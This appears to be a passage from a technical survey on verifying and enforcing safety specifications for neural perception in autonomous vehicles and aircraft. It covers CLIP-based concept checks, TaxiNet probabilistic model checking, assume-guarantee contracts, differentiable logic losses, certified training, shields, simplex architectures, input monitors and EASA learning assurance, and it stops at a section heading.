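Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, define a small logic called Con_spec. It has two kinds of basic statement, which "and", "or" and "not" can combine. The statement predict(c) means that the classifier assigns the image to class c, and A > B means that the image shows concept A more strongly than concept B. One of their rules is

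predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

In other words, whenever the network classifies an image as a truck, the image must show wheels more strongly than ears. A similar rule for road signs might be predict(stop sign) ⇒ octagon > triangle.

A program can check such a rule only if "more strongly" has a numerical meaning. Mangal and colleagues take this meaning from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts each image and each caption into a vector of 512 numbers, and it is trained so that the two vectors point in similar directions when the caption fits the image. The direction for a concept is the average of the vectors for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and that direction.

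The network they wanted to verify was ResNet18, an image classifier that also represents each image as 512 numbers, w, just before its last layer. They fitted a linear map, z = Mw + d, that converts these numbers into an approximation of CLIP's. If q is the direction of a concept, scaled to length 1, the comparison becomes

q_wheels · z > q_ears · z,

because the length of z appears on both sides and cancels. The last layer of the network is linear too, so a violation of the whole rule is a solution to a set of linear inequalities in w. A standard solver can search for one in seconds, and it never has to analyse the many layers that process the pixels.

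They tried this on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, in which people had marked 18 attributes such as wheels and ears. From these marks they derived 522 comparisons that ought to hold, 72 of them for trucks. ResNet18 classified 96.7 per cent of the test images correctly, and most of the truck comparisons held in a high proportion of the truck photographs. The exceptions involved the concept "text", which would be a concern if the model had to recognise a sign with a word on it.

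The proofs were less successful. The researchers searched boxes that covered the range of each of the 512 numbers over all images the network called "truck", and found violations. Using smaller boxes around groups of similar images reduced the violations. Every rule held in three boxes, but each contained only a single point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness. They attribute many of the violations to points in the boxes that correspond to no real image.

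New images can also fall outside the boxes. If a box is built from 2,000 images and the 512 numbers vary independently, about 40 per cent of new images will have at least one number outside the box's range. The numbers are correlated in practice, so the true share is probably lower, but a proof about the box does not cover those images.

A more basic objection is that the link between words and images is itself learned. The linear map accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's numbers. In one example, CLIP correctly classifies a photograph of an aeroplane, but classifies it as a ship when given the numbers mapped from ResNet18. Mangal and colleagues accept that their proofs are sound only relative to this link, which they test statistically and expect to improve as vision-language models get larger. A safety case that relied on such a proof would still need evidence about CLIP's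 data and behaviour as well as the detector's.

The rules in their reported results also run in the less useful direction for a stop sign, from the network's prediction to the sign's features. A rule that starts with predict(stop sign) applies only when the network reports one, so a missed sign can never violate it. The rule could still expose a detector that has learned to report any red object at a junction. Ruling out misses would require proving the converse, that a red octagon with the right letters implies the prediction "stop sign". The logic can express this, but the proof would then depend entirely on whether CLIP recognizes the faded sign that the detector misses.

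### Replacing the camera and network with a table

A requirement on the whole vehicle is much easier to write than one on its perception component. TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a picture from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction, and both limits are simple inequalities.

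Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, check these limits without analysing the network at all:

1. They divide the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, and treat anything beyond the limits as an error state.
2. They run the network on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it reports each band for each true band.
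3. They combine these frequencies with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the total probability of all reports that make the controller steer the aircraft from s to s′.
4. A program called PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the probability of reaching the error state within a given number of steps.

The frequencies for heading were:

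| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The size of the network does not affect this calculation, because only the network's outputs enter the table. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

A single table can hide the conditions that matter most. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network judged the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would break either limit in two successive periods of 20 steps:

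| Light | Probability of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

These are worst cases over all starts in which the aircraft has at least a 90 per cent probability of being centred and pointing straight. The single table overstates the danger on a bright day by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. Watson and colleagues warn that the absolute figures should be taken "with a grain of salt" because the aircraft model is so coarse. The contrast between bright and dark seems more reliable, because it reflects a large difference in the network's measured accuracy.

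They also derive a bound for longer runs. Suppose that, from any start meeting some condition, the probability of an error in one period is at most ε, and that an aircraft without an error ends the period meeting the same condition. The probability of an error in k periods is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright light they prove this with ε = 0.01, which allows an error probability of up to 63 per cent after 100 periods. If bright and dark periods can occur in any order, the smallest ε they report is 0.306, and the bound exceeds 80 per cent after five periods. The true probabilities may be much lower, but the bound is of little use for a long taxi route in changing light.

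### What the table leaves out

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images are independent samples from the conditions in service and that those conditions do not change. Their model also draws a new error at every step. According to their tables, when the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, the network outputs the correct position and a heading to the left with a probability of 0.842 × 0.304, or about 26 per cent. The controller then turns the aircraft right, which leaves it to the right of the centre line and pointing right. If the network gives the same output again, the controller turns the aircraft further right and its heading exceeds 35 degrees.

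According to the tables, that second report has a probability of 0.339 × 0.107, or about 3.6 per cent, and the whole sequence about 0.9 per cent. But if a shadow on the taxiway caused the first error and is still in view, the network may well repeat the error, and the probability of the whole sequence could approach 26 per cent. Errors cluster in the same way in the stop sign example, which is why a rate per frame is misleading there.

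Zeros in the tables also need care. The network did not report a position on the right for any of the 398 images taken from the far left of the taxiway, so the model assigns this error a probability of zero. The true rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the error could steer the aircraft off the edge.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to include this kind of uncertainty in the final probability, using a tool that calculates confidence intervals. The tool could handle at most four steps in two hours, and only when they left out errors they had never observed. A safety case would need the interval, but for a run of realistic length they could calculate only the point estimate.

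### A contract for the stop sign

An assume-guarantee contract, a different approach to the same division of the system, states what the controller assumes about the network's reports and what the vehicle then guarantees. The whole system is safe if the controller and vehicle are safe whenever the assumption holds, and the camera and network satisfy it.

For example, a car at 30 mph that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 30 metres to stop. Suppose the stop sign stands at the line, and the controller brakes to a halt from the first frame in which the estimated distance is 32 metres or less. The contract assumes that the estimate is never wrong by more than 1.5 metres during the approach. The proof is short:

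- In the last frame before braking, the estimate was more than 32 metres, so the true distance was more than 30.5 metres.
- The car travels about 0.45 metres between frames, so it starts to brake with more than 30 metres left.
- It therefore stops before the line.

This covers every approach at that speed, and the proof does not refer to pixels. It also gives a reason to limit position error. The 1.2-metre limit in the detector's requirements would satisfy the assumption by a small margin.

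The verifiers then have to show that the detector satisfies the assumption, and on real roads they can do this only by sampling. They count an encounter as a failure if any estimate during the approach is wrong by more than 1.5 metres. As before, 14,978 randomly drawn encounters without a failure would support a limit of 1 in 5,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The proof carries this figure over to the car:

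P(car overruns the line) ≤ P(assumption fails) + P(car does not behave as modelled).

The claim about the car has the same 95 per cent confidence as the statistic and depends on the same random sampling, however rigorous the proof about the controller is. The second term can also be large. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 36 metres to stop, so it would overrun the line even with perfect estimates.

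The statistic also has to measure failures per encounter, because the assumption is about encounters. Each approach has about 112 frames, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 frames could still break the assumption in 11 per cent of encounters.

The contract is still useful because it lets the verifiers test the detector on recorded drives, without braking a real car. After the detector is retrained, they have to repeat the tests but not the proof. Changing the car's brakes requires redoing the proof, but the tests remain valid as long as the assumption stays the same.

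### Deriving the weakest assumption

An error limit of 1.5 metres in every frame is stricter than necessary. For example, an estimate that is 10 metres too high does no harm when the sign is 70 metres away. The car stops in time if and only if at least one estimate falls to 32 metres or less before the true distance drops below 30, so this condition is the weakest sufficient assumption about the detector. It still allows the car to brake far too early. If engineers also want to protect the car behind, they must add a limit on early braking to the guarantee before they derive the assumption.

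For TaxiNet, a program can derive the assumption, as *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows. The algorithm leaves out the network and allows its reports to take any value. It combines the controller and the aircraft model into one state diagram, then works backwards from the error state. It marks every state from which the aircraft will reach an error whatever the network reports, and forbids each report that leads to a marked state. The remaining reports make up the weakest assumption.

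In a coarse version with three positions and three headings, suppose the aircraft is right of the centre line and pointing right. The assumption permits three of the nine possible reports:

- right of centre, pointing right
- right of centre, pointing straight
- centred, pointing right

Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. Developers can test a network against such rules on labelled images without penalising harmless errors. Boeing has used the rules to help work out its requirements for the network. The method also works with finer divisions. With 303 possible reports, the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, while the derived assumption has only 301 and took 82 seconds to compute.

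These rules refer to the aircraft's true position, which is unknown in operation. For a runtime monitor, Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of reports. In the coarse version it has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The numbers match because the model has a known starting point and no randomness in the aircraft's movement, so the commands alone determine where the aircraft is. The monitor in effect tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning and flags any report that would steer it from its calculated position into an error.

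With this monitor in place, PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never breaks its limits, however badly the network performs. The guarantee depends instead on the aircraft model being accurate. A gust of wind or a slippery surface would move a real aircraft away from its calculated position, and the monitor might then permit a dangerous report.

The network's accuracy still determines how often the monitor raises an alarm. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated for two networks that the probability of at least one alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer. It does so more slowly for the more accurate network. Developers also have to decide how the aircraft should respond to an alarm and show that this response is safe.

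### Guaranteed safe AI

The TaxiNet analysis has three ingredients: a mathematical model of the aircraft and its perception, a safety property, and a program that checks the property against the model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same structure for AI systems in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three parts:

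- a world model, which describes how the system's environment behaves and how the system affects it
- a safety specification, which is a property the system should satisfy
- a verifier, which provides the assurance that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model

Such a guarantee applies to the world model, not the world itself. A world model for a car at a junction has to include other drivers, and nobody can reliably predict what they will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not require a complete model. The necessary detail depends on the specification and the context of use. A set or probability distribution of models can express uncertainty, and the model should be cautious where feasible. For example, it could include every physically possible acceleration of other cars.

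This is a good reply where physics sets useful limits, but too much caution can keep a system from operating. A car that assumes every approaching vehicle might swerve into it could never leave the junction. The same problem arises on a small scale in TaxiNet. If the model allows the network to report anything, there is no guarantee without a monitor that may stop the aircraft.

Critics can also object that writing the specification is the hard part. "Stay within 8 metres" is easy to write, but "do not harm anyone" raises the same difficulty as "contains a pedestrian". Defenders can answer that developers should start with narrow systems whose dangers they can state precisely. That seems reasonable for cars and aircraft, but it is unclear how far the proposal would extend to systems with more general tasks.

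A third worry is that proofs about large networks take too long. One possible answer, based on the stop sign contract, is to verify a small controller and assume that the network's outputs are accurate. But the proof then depends on evidence for that assumption, and for perception that evidence is still statistical.

Later work has concentrated on the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that verification tools can analyse, and points to research in which a learned model's error can be measured. It sets out a research programme but does not demonstrate a complete system. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or control can still lead to dangerous decisions.

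Small errors in a world model also accumulate. Suppose that at each step the model assigns at most 1 per cent of the probability to the wrong next states. Over 40 steps, its estimate of the probability of an accident could be wrong by up to 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percentage points, which is far larger than the 3 per cent accident probability that Watson and colleagues calculated for TaxiNet in bright light. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point over 40 steps, the model would have to be accurate to about 0.025 per cent at each step. A table based on 11,108 images is far too coarse to establish that accuracy.

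## Enforcing a specification during training and in operation

Verification can show that a trained network breaks a rule, but it does not repair the network. Developers can try to prevent violations by adding the rule to the training loss or building it into the network's output. They can also leave the network unchanged and equip the car with a mechanism that blocks dangerous actions.

### A rule as a penalty

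An optimiser cannot use a logical rule directly, because the rule is either true or false and the optimiser needs a number it can lower in small steps. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes a differentiable logic as a language for writing specifications, together with a translation of each expression into a loss function.

Suppose a detector gives each object a probability A of being a stop sign and a probability B of being a traffic sign of any kind. The rule is "if stop sign, then traffic sign". For one object the detector gives A = 0.9 and B = 0.4, which conflicts with the rule.

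The semantic loss of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treats the two outputs as independent and calculates the probability that the rule holds. The rule permits three combinations:

- both true: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- both false: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- only B true: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

They add up to 0.46, and the penalty is −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78.

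DL2, a differentiable logic from 2019, translates rules made of comparisons into penalties. It turns "a ≤ b" into max(a − b, 0), "and" into a sum, and "or" into a product (*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, 2026). It has no translation for "if", so the engineer has to rewrite a rule such as "if A then B", for example as "A ≤ 0.5 or B ≥ 0.5". When A is 0.9 and B is 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the engineer writes the rule as "A ≤ B" instead, the penalty is 0.5. Semantic loss avoids this ambiguity because logically equivalent rules always get the same penalty, but it can take a lot of computation for complicated rules.

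The difference affects what the network learns. If A falls to 0.49, the first DL2 penalty drops to zero and stops influencing training, while the semantic loss is still 0.35. The slopes also differ. At the original values, semantic loss pushes B up 1.5 times as hard as it pushes A down, while the same ratio for the DL2 product is four.

Lowering A is dangerous because the network can satisfy the rule by no longer recognising stop signs. For a faint sign with A = 0.6 and B = 0.1, both penalties lower A more strongly than they raise B. Unlabelled images lack the correct label that would counteract this.

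Li, Liu and colleagues observed this shortcut with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024). They removed the labels from all the sixes and supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a nine, the image is a six. Networks trained with DL2 tended to satisfy the rule by no longer recognising the upside-down images as nines. Li and colleagues then gave each half of the rule its own weight and adjusted the weights during training, which raised accuracy to 98.8 per cent, about as high as with all the labels.

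Rules are most useful when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a digit classifier with only 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Adding the rule that every image shows exactly one digit raised its accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions, which uses no logical rule, reached 96.3 per cent. When all the images were labelled, the rule made almost no difference.

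Developers must also choose how much weight to give the penalty relative to the ordinary loss. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found that this weight is hard to tune and has a large effect, so the weight and the reason for choosing it belong in the training log.

### One specification for training and proof

Developers who write a property once for training and again for verification may end up with two different properties. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a specification language that avoids this. The engineer declares the network's inputs and outputs and writes the property with words such as "forall" and "and". The Vehicle compiler turns this specification into both a loss for training and a query for a verifier. It can then export the verified property to an interactive theorem prover, a program in which people build machine-checked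 proofs. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses Vehicle to combine a property of a network with a proof about the surrounding system, such as a car and its controller.

The verification step is necessary because a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the rule holds. The penalty covers only the inputs tried during training, when the "forall" becomes a search for bad inputs near each example. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, measured the difference on handwritten digits. The rule was local robustness, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives average percentages of test images over five training runs. QLL is their logic, and Gödel logic is older and uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum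 for "or".

| Penalty | Attack found no violation | Verifier proved the rule | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gödel logic | 94.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| DL2 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| QLL | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

With Gödel logic, the attack failed on almost 95 per cent of the images, yet the verifier found a violation on nearly all of the images it examined. This is probably because the attack follows the slope of the penalty, which is zero wherever the rule holds, so the attack has no direction to search in. A team that relied on the attack would have put a badly wrong figure in its safety case. QLL did best, but its share of proofs varied between runs with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative.

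### Certified training

Certified training bounds the worst case instead of searching for bad inputs. For each training image, the program propagates intervals through the network and calculates the loss from the least favourable ends of the output intervals.

Suppose a network scores a photograph of a stop sign 2.0 for "stop sign" and 1.0 for "speed limit". The usual classification loss is ln(1 + e^(1.0 − 2.0)) ≈ 0.31. If small pixel changes can move the "stop sign" score between 1.2 and 2.8 and the "speed limit" score between 0.5 and 1.6, the bound on the loss uses the lowest "stop sign" score and the highest "speed limit" score, which gives ln(1 + e^(1.6 − 1.2)) ≈ 0.91. The optimiser lowers this bound until, ideally, the intervals no longer overlap, which would prove local robustness for that photograph.

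Interval bounds tend to be loose, so training favours networks for which they are tight. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports that this restriction severely reduces ordinary accuracy. Newer methods lose less accuracy by bounding only part of the permitted region or by mixing the bound with an ordinary attack. With these methods, a low training loss no longer proves that the network meets the specification, so a verifier has to check the finished network.

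Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give current figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When each pixel value may change by up to two of its 255 steps, one of their best networks classifies 79.87 per cent of the test images correctly and is provably robust on 64.54 per cent (its certified accuracy). With changes of up to eight steps, another network achieves 50.98 and 35.35 per cent, and a different setting lowers certified accuracy by about one point but raises ordinary accuracy by five. Conventionally trained networks commonly exceed 90 per cent ordinary accuracy on these photographs.

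Even these figures are too high, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings on the test images, as is common in the field, with 300 trials per method. When they tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse at the two-step limit. They also find that progress on larger changes has stalled.

Certified training currently seems a poor choice for the stop-sign detector. The detector would probably miss more signs in ordinary conditions, and the proofs would cover only pixel changes much smaller than those that fog causes. Certified training makes more sense for a small network with a few sensor inputs, where the bounds are tighter and the permitted ranges have a physical meaning.

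### Outputs that cannot break a rule

Some rules concern only the relation between a network's outputs, and developers can build these into the network. Suppose a network gives an image the score A for "stop sign" and B for "traffic sign". To enforce the rule "if stop sign, then traffic sign", a final layer can replace B with max(A, B). If A = 0.9 and B = 0.4, the layer outputs 0.9 for both. The traffic sign score can then never be lower than the stop sign score, whatever the image or the weights, so retraining the network doesn't invalidate the proof. But the car must use the same threshold for both labels. If it accepts stop signs at 0.3 and traffic signs only at 0.5, an output of 0.4 for both still breaks the rule.

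The best-known test of such rules on driving data is *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022). It uses 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which people had labelled every road user and traffic light from a set of 41 labels. The researchers wrote 243 rules that all the labels obey. Most rules forbid a pair of labels, such as a red and a green light at once. The rules permit about five million of the roughly two trillion possible combinations of labels.

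Six standard models broke at least one rule in more than 90 per cent of their predictions at every confidence threshold, and in up to 99 per cent at a threshold of 0.9. Two of the rules require certain labels to be present, so a prediction with no labels breaks both. Many violations at high thresholds are probably omissions of this kind, which are less alarming. But all six models also labelled some traffic lights as both red and green.

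Giunchiglia and colleagues first added the rules to the training loss, using three kinds of fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. This never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. They then passed each prediction to a solver that changes labels until all the rules hold. This removed every violation and took at most about a millisecond.

The solver needs a policy for choosing which labels to change. Changing as few as possible lowered the accuracy of all six models. Discouraging changes to reliable labels never lowered it. For the most accurate combination, mean average precision rose from 30.78 without the rules to 31.78 with the training penalty, and to 31.81 with the solver as well. The training penalty therefore produced nearly all of this small gain, although compliance came entirely from the solver. Selection may explain part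 of the gain, since the reported figures are the best over several penalty weights and thresholds.

A consistent output can still be wrong, and a correction can even cause a missed detection. One of the solver's policies bases the penalty for changing a label on the model's confidence. The faint sign has A = 0.6 and B = 0.1. If both labels are equally reliable, removing "stop sign" has a penalty of 0.6 and adding "traffic sign" has a penalty of 0.9, so the solver removes "stop sign". The layer that outputs max(A, B) would have kept it. Developers therefore need to check how a method restores consistency, as well as whether it does.

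The max layer can't express some of the rules in the driving data, such as the one about red and green lights. Flinkow and colleagues list newer layers that handle more complicated constraints, but all of them need rules without exceptions. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere, and enforcing the rule would make the model's output contradict what the camera shows. Rules that relate outputs to each other also can't reveal a stop sign that the detector missed entirely.

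### A shield, step by step

A shield checks each action a controller chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the method for controllers that learn by trial and error. It also describes a variant that gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. Both versions calculate the shield from a model of the environment and don't require knowledge of how the controller works.

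Consider a car approaching a stop line. Once a second, its controller chooses to brake, hold its speed or speed up. Braking lowers the speed by 3 metres per second and speeding up raises it by the same amount, to a maximum of 12. An engineer builds the shield as follows:

1. Define the error: the car crosses the line without having stopped.
2. Find the safe states. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if some strategy keeps the system safe whatever the environment does. Here that strategy is to keep braking, which takes v²/6 metres from speed v. At 12 metres per second, the car needs 24 metres.
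3. Allow an action only if it leads to another safe state. Holding 12 metres per second uses up 12 metres and leaves the car needing 24 more, so the shield allows it only from 36 metres or further away.
4. Store the results in a table, which gives the shortest distance to the line, in metres, at which each action is allowed.

| Speed (metres per second) | Brake | Hold | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
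| 12 | 24 | 36 | not possible |
| 9 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 34.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 21 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the line at 12 metres per second, and a faulty controller chooses "hold" every second. The shield replaces the first two choices with braking, which brings the car to 12 metres from the line at 6 metres per second. It allows the third "hold", because 12 metres is just enough to keep that speed for one second and then stop. It then brakes twice more, and the car stops exactly at the line.

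The guarantee holds for any controller, but it assumes that the shield uses the true distance to the line. If the car is always 2 metres closer than estimated, the same sequence takes it 2 metres past the line. If the error has a known limit, such as the 1.5 metres in the previous section's contract, the shield can subtract that limit from every estimate. A missed sign is worse, because the shield then has no line to protect and allows every action. A shield that relies on the stop-sign detector therefore can't protect the car against the detector's most dangerous failure. It needs another source of information, such as a map of stop lines and a reliable measurement of the car's position.

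The shield's model of the environment must also be correct. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates this model automatically for small grid worlds, including a slippery cliff above lava where no action may be perfectly safe. The shield for that world compares the risk of falling with a threshold instead of requiring certainty. Generating the model is easy for a game whose rules are already in the computer, but a model of a real car requires measurements, such as how well it brakes on wet leaves. The shields also ran during training, so the controller did not have to learn to avoid danger by itself. Such a controller may be unsafe without its shield, so the safety case should treat the two as one design.

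### The simplex arrangement

The simplex arrangement hands full control to a simple backup controller instead of correcting single actions. A monitor switches from the main controller, which is capable but not fully verified, to the backup before a violation becomes unavoidable. For the approaching car, the backup might do nothing but brake at 3 metres per second squared. The monitor must then switch while the distance left is at least the car's stopping distance plus the distance it covers before the next check.

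In the usual version, engineers verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes designs that assume nothing about the backup. The system computes what the backup would do next and stores that plan if it is safe. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last safe plan. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this approach is safe. In its case study, the approach prevents collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks that fly them occasionally give unsafe commands.

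In the traditional arrangement, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds conditions for switching back to the neural controller and retrains it on the situations in which it failed. Retraining may improve the controller, but it also changes the weights, so the controller needs to be tested again.

A simplex arrangement needs a fallback that is safe from every state in which the monitor may switch to it. Braking to a halt works at a junction but can cause a crash on a motorway, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. The monitor also depends on the true state, as a shield does. Even so, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the arrangement as a practical complement to testing and proof while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible.

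### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Shields and simplex monitors check actions and states. Another kind of monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. A common design measures the distance between the network's activations for a new image and those for the training images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. A threshold exceeded by 1 per cent of familiar images gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent on such images.

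Suppose the detector misses 1 sign in 1,000 and the monitor fails to flag 10 per cent of unfamiliar images. Multiplying the two gives a combined rate of 1 in 10,000, but the correct formula is

P(miss and no alarm) = P(miss) × P(no alarm | miss).

The 10 per cent must therefore hold for the signs that the detector actually misses. Testers often measure it on images chosen for being unusual, such as snow scenes. But if the detector misses half-hidden signs because the annotators skipped them, the monitor will treat these signs as familiar, since the training data contain many of them. If the monitor fails to flag 60 per cent of the real misses, the combined rate is only about 1 in 1,700.

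The monitor must catch 29 of the detector's misses in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it overlooks fewer than 10 per cent of them. If the detector misses 1 sign in 1,000, collecting 29 misses takes about 29,000 encounters. Testing the detector and monitor together against a failure limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 encounters without a failure, so splitting the claim into one about the detector and one about the monitor barely reduces the number of encounters needed.

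False alarms can outnumber real ones. With one stop sign every 20 miles, the detector misses a sign about once in 20,000 miles. If the monitor gives a false alarm at 1 per cent of the other signs, it produces ten false alarms over the same distance, and about eleven in twelve alarms are false. If the car brakes at every alarm, the monitor may cause more harm than it prevents. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes three measures: how much safer the monitor makes the system (which can be negative), how much danger remains compared with a perfect component, and how much performance the system loses.

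### Choosing a method

| Method | Evidence it adds | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-based loss | A reason to expect fewer violations, which a test or proof must confirm | Labels are scarce, or an earlier proof has failed |
| Certified training | A network for which more robustness proofs succeed | The network is small and can afford to lose accuracy |
| Constrained output layer | Proof that the outputs never contradict each other | The rules have no exceptions and other software relies on them |
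| Shield | Proof that no unsafe action gets through, given the model and the true state | A source other than the learned component can measure the state |
| Simplex arrangement | Proof that the backup can take over in time, under the same conditions | A simple safe fallback is always within reach |
| Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Measured rates of overlooked failures and false alarms | The car can respond safely to frequent alarms, and enough real failures are on record |

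For the stop sign, a shield that uses a map looks like the best option, because a faded or half-hidden sign doesn't affect the map. The shield won't help at a temporary sign or a new junction, where the car still depends on the detector. An output layer is easy enough to add anyway, but it mainly protects the software that reads the labels. A logic-based loss could make use of the fleet's unlabelled video, provided the team checks afterwards whether the detector has learned to satisfy the rule by reporting fewer signs.

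## What standards and regulators ask for

The authority that has to accept this evidence partly determines whether it is sufficient. As of October 2026, the main European, US and international documents written for learned components in aircraft, cars and trains were all drafts, voluntary standards or non-binding guidance. Aviation has made the most progress, and EASA has published the most detailed account of what it expects.

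### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

EASA calls its process learning assurance. Developers use it to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and generalises well enough. The agency's concept paper divides the work into numbered objectives, and Bezzecchi and colleagues explain the main ones. For a detector that reads signs beside a taxiway, the steps would be:

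1. Requirements. The team takes the requirements that the aircraft's safety assessment allocates to the detector, and defines its operational design domain. This definition must also guide how the team selects, collects and prepares data, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out.
2. Data management. The team collects and labels images, divides them into training, validation and test sets, and verifies them against its data quality requirements (objectives DM-07 and DM-08).
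3. Learning management. The team chooses the architecture, metrics and settings, and identifies the hardware and software it will use for training (LM-03).
4. Training. The team trains the model, records the results and documents any later change that could affect its behaviour (LM-06).
5. Verification of the trained model. The team tests the model on independent data, provides numerical bounds on generalisation (LM-04), and checks stability and robustness. It then confirms that this verification is complete (LM-16).
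6. Implementation. The team converts the model for the aircraft's computer.
7. Verification of the deployed model. The team checks the converted model on that computer, integrates it into the aircraft's systems, and verifies the original requirements.

Applicants who claim that their training process reliably produces safe models must also show that the training tools can be trusted, which is called tool qualification. EASA would rather they relied on the finished model. It therefore gives little credit for an orderly training process alone, which seems right because models from the same process can differ a lot.

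Completeness is probably the hardest demand to meet. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the operational design domain contains no safety gaps. The agency suggests dividing the domain into boxes and measuring how much data falls in each. Ten conditions with five ranges each would produce 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, boxes. EASA doesn't prescribe tools or methods for meeting its objectives, so each applicant has to propose its own and persuade the agency to accept them.

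Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods among the techniques that EASA is exploring for meeting its objectives. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes those objectives as requiring verification against a formal specification. EASA probably doesn't mean a symbolic specification of every correct output. No camera-based detector could comply with that, because nobody can write a formula for the images that contain a sign, yet EASA's own worked examples include a visual landing system and an automatic taxiing system.

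Applicants also have to make the model explainable to engineers and investigators, who need enough detail to trace a failure, and to pilots, who need enough to judge an output when they see it. If full insight into the model isn't possible, EASA expects additional safety measures.

EASA applies the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, through special conditions that it sets for individual products. The paper is not binding, and following it doesn't guarantee approval. Initially, the agency will accept only offline supervised learning, and it will not accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B.

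### NPA 2025-07 and the third concept paper

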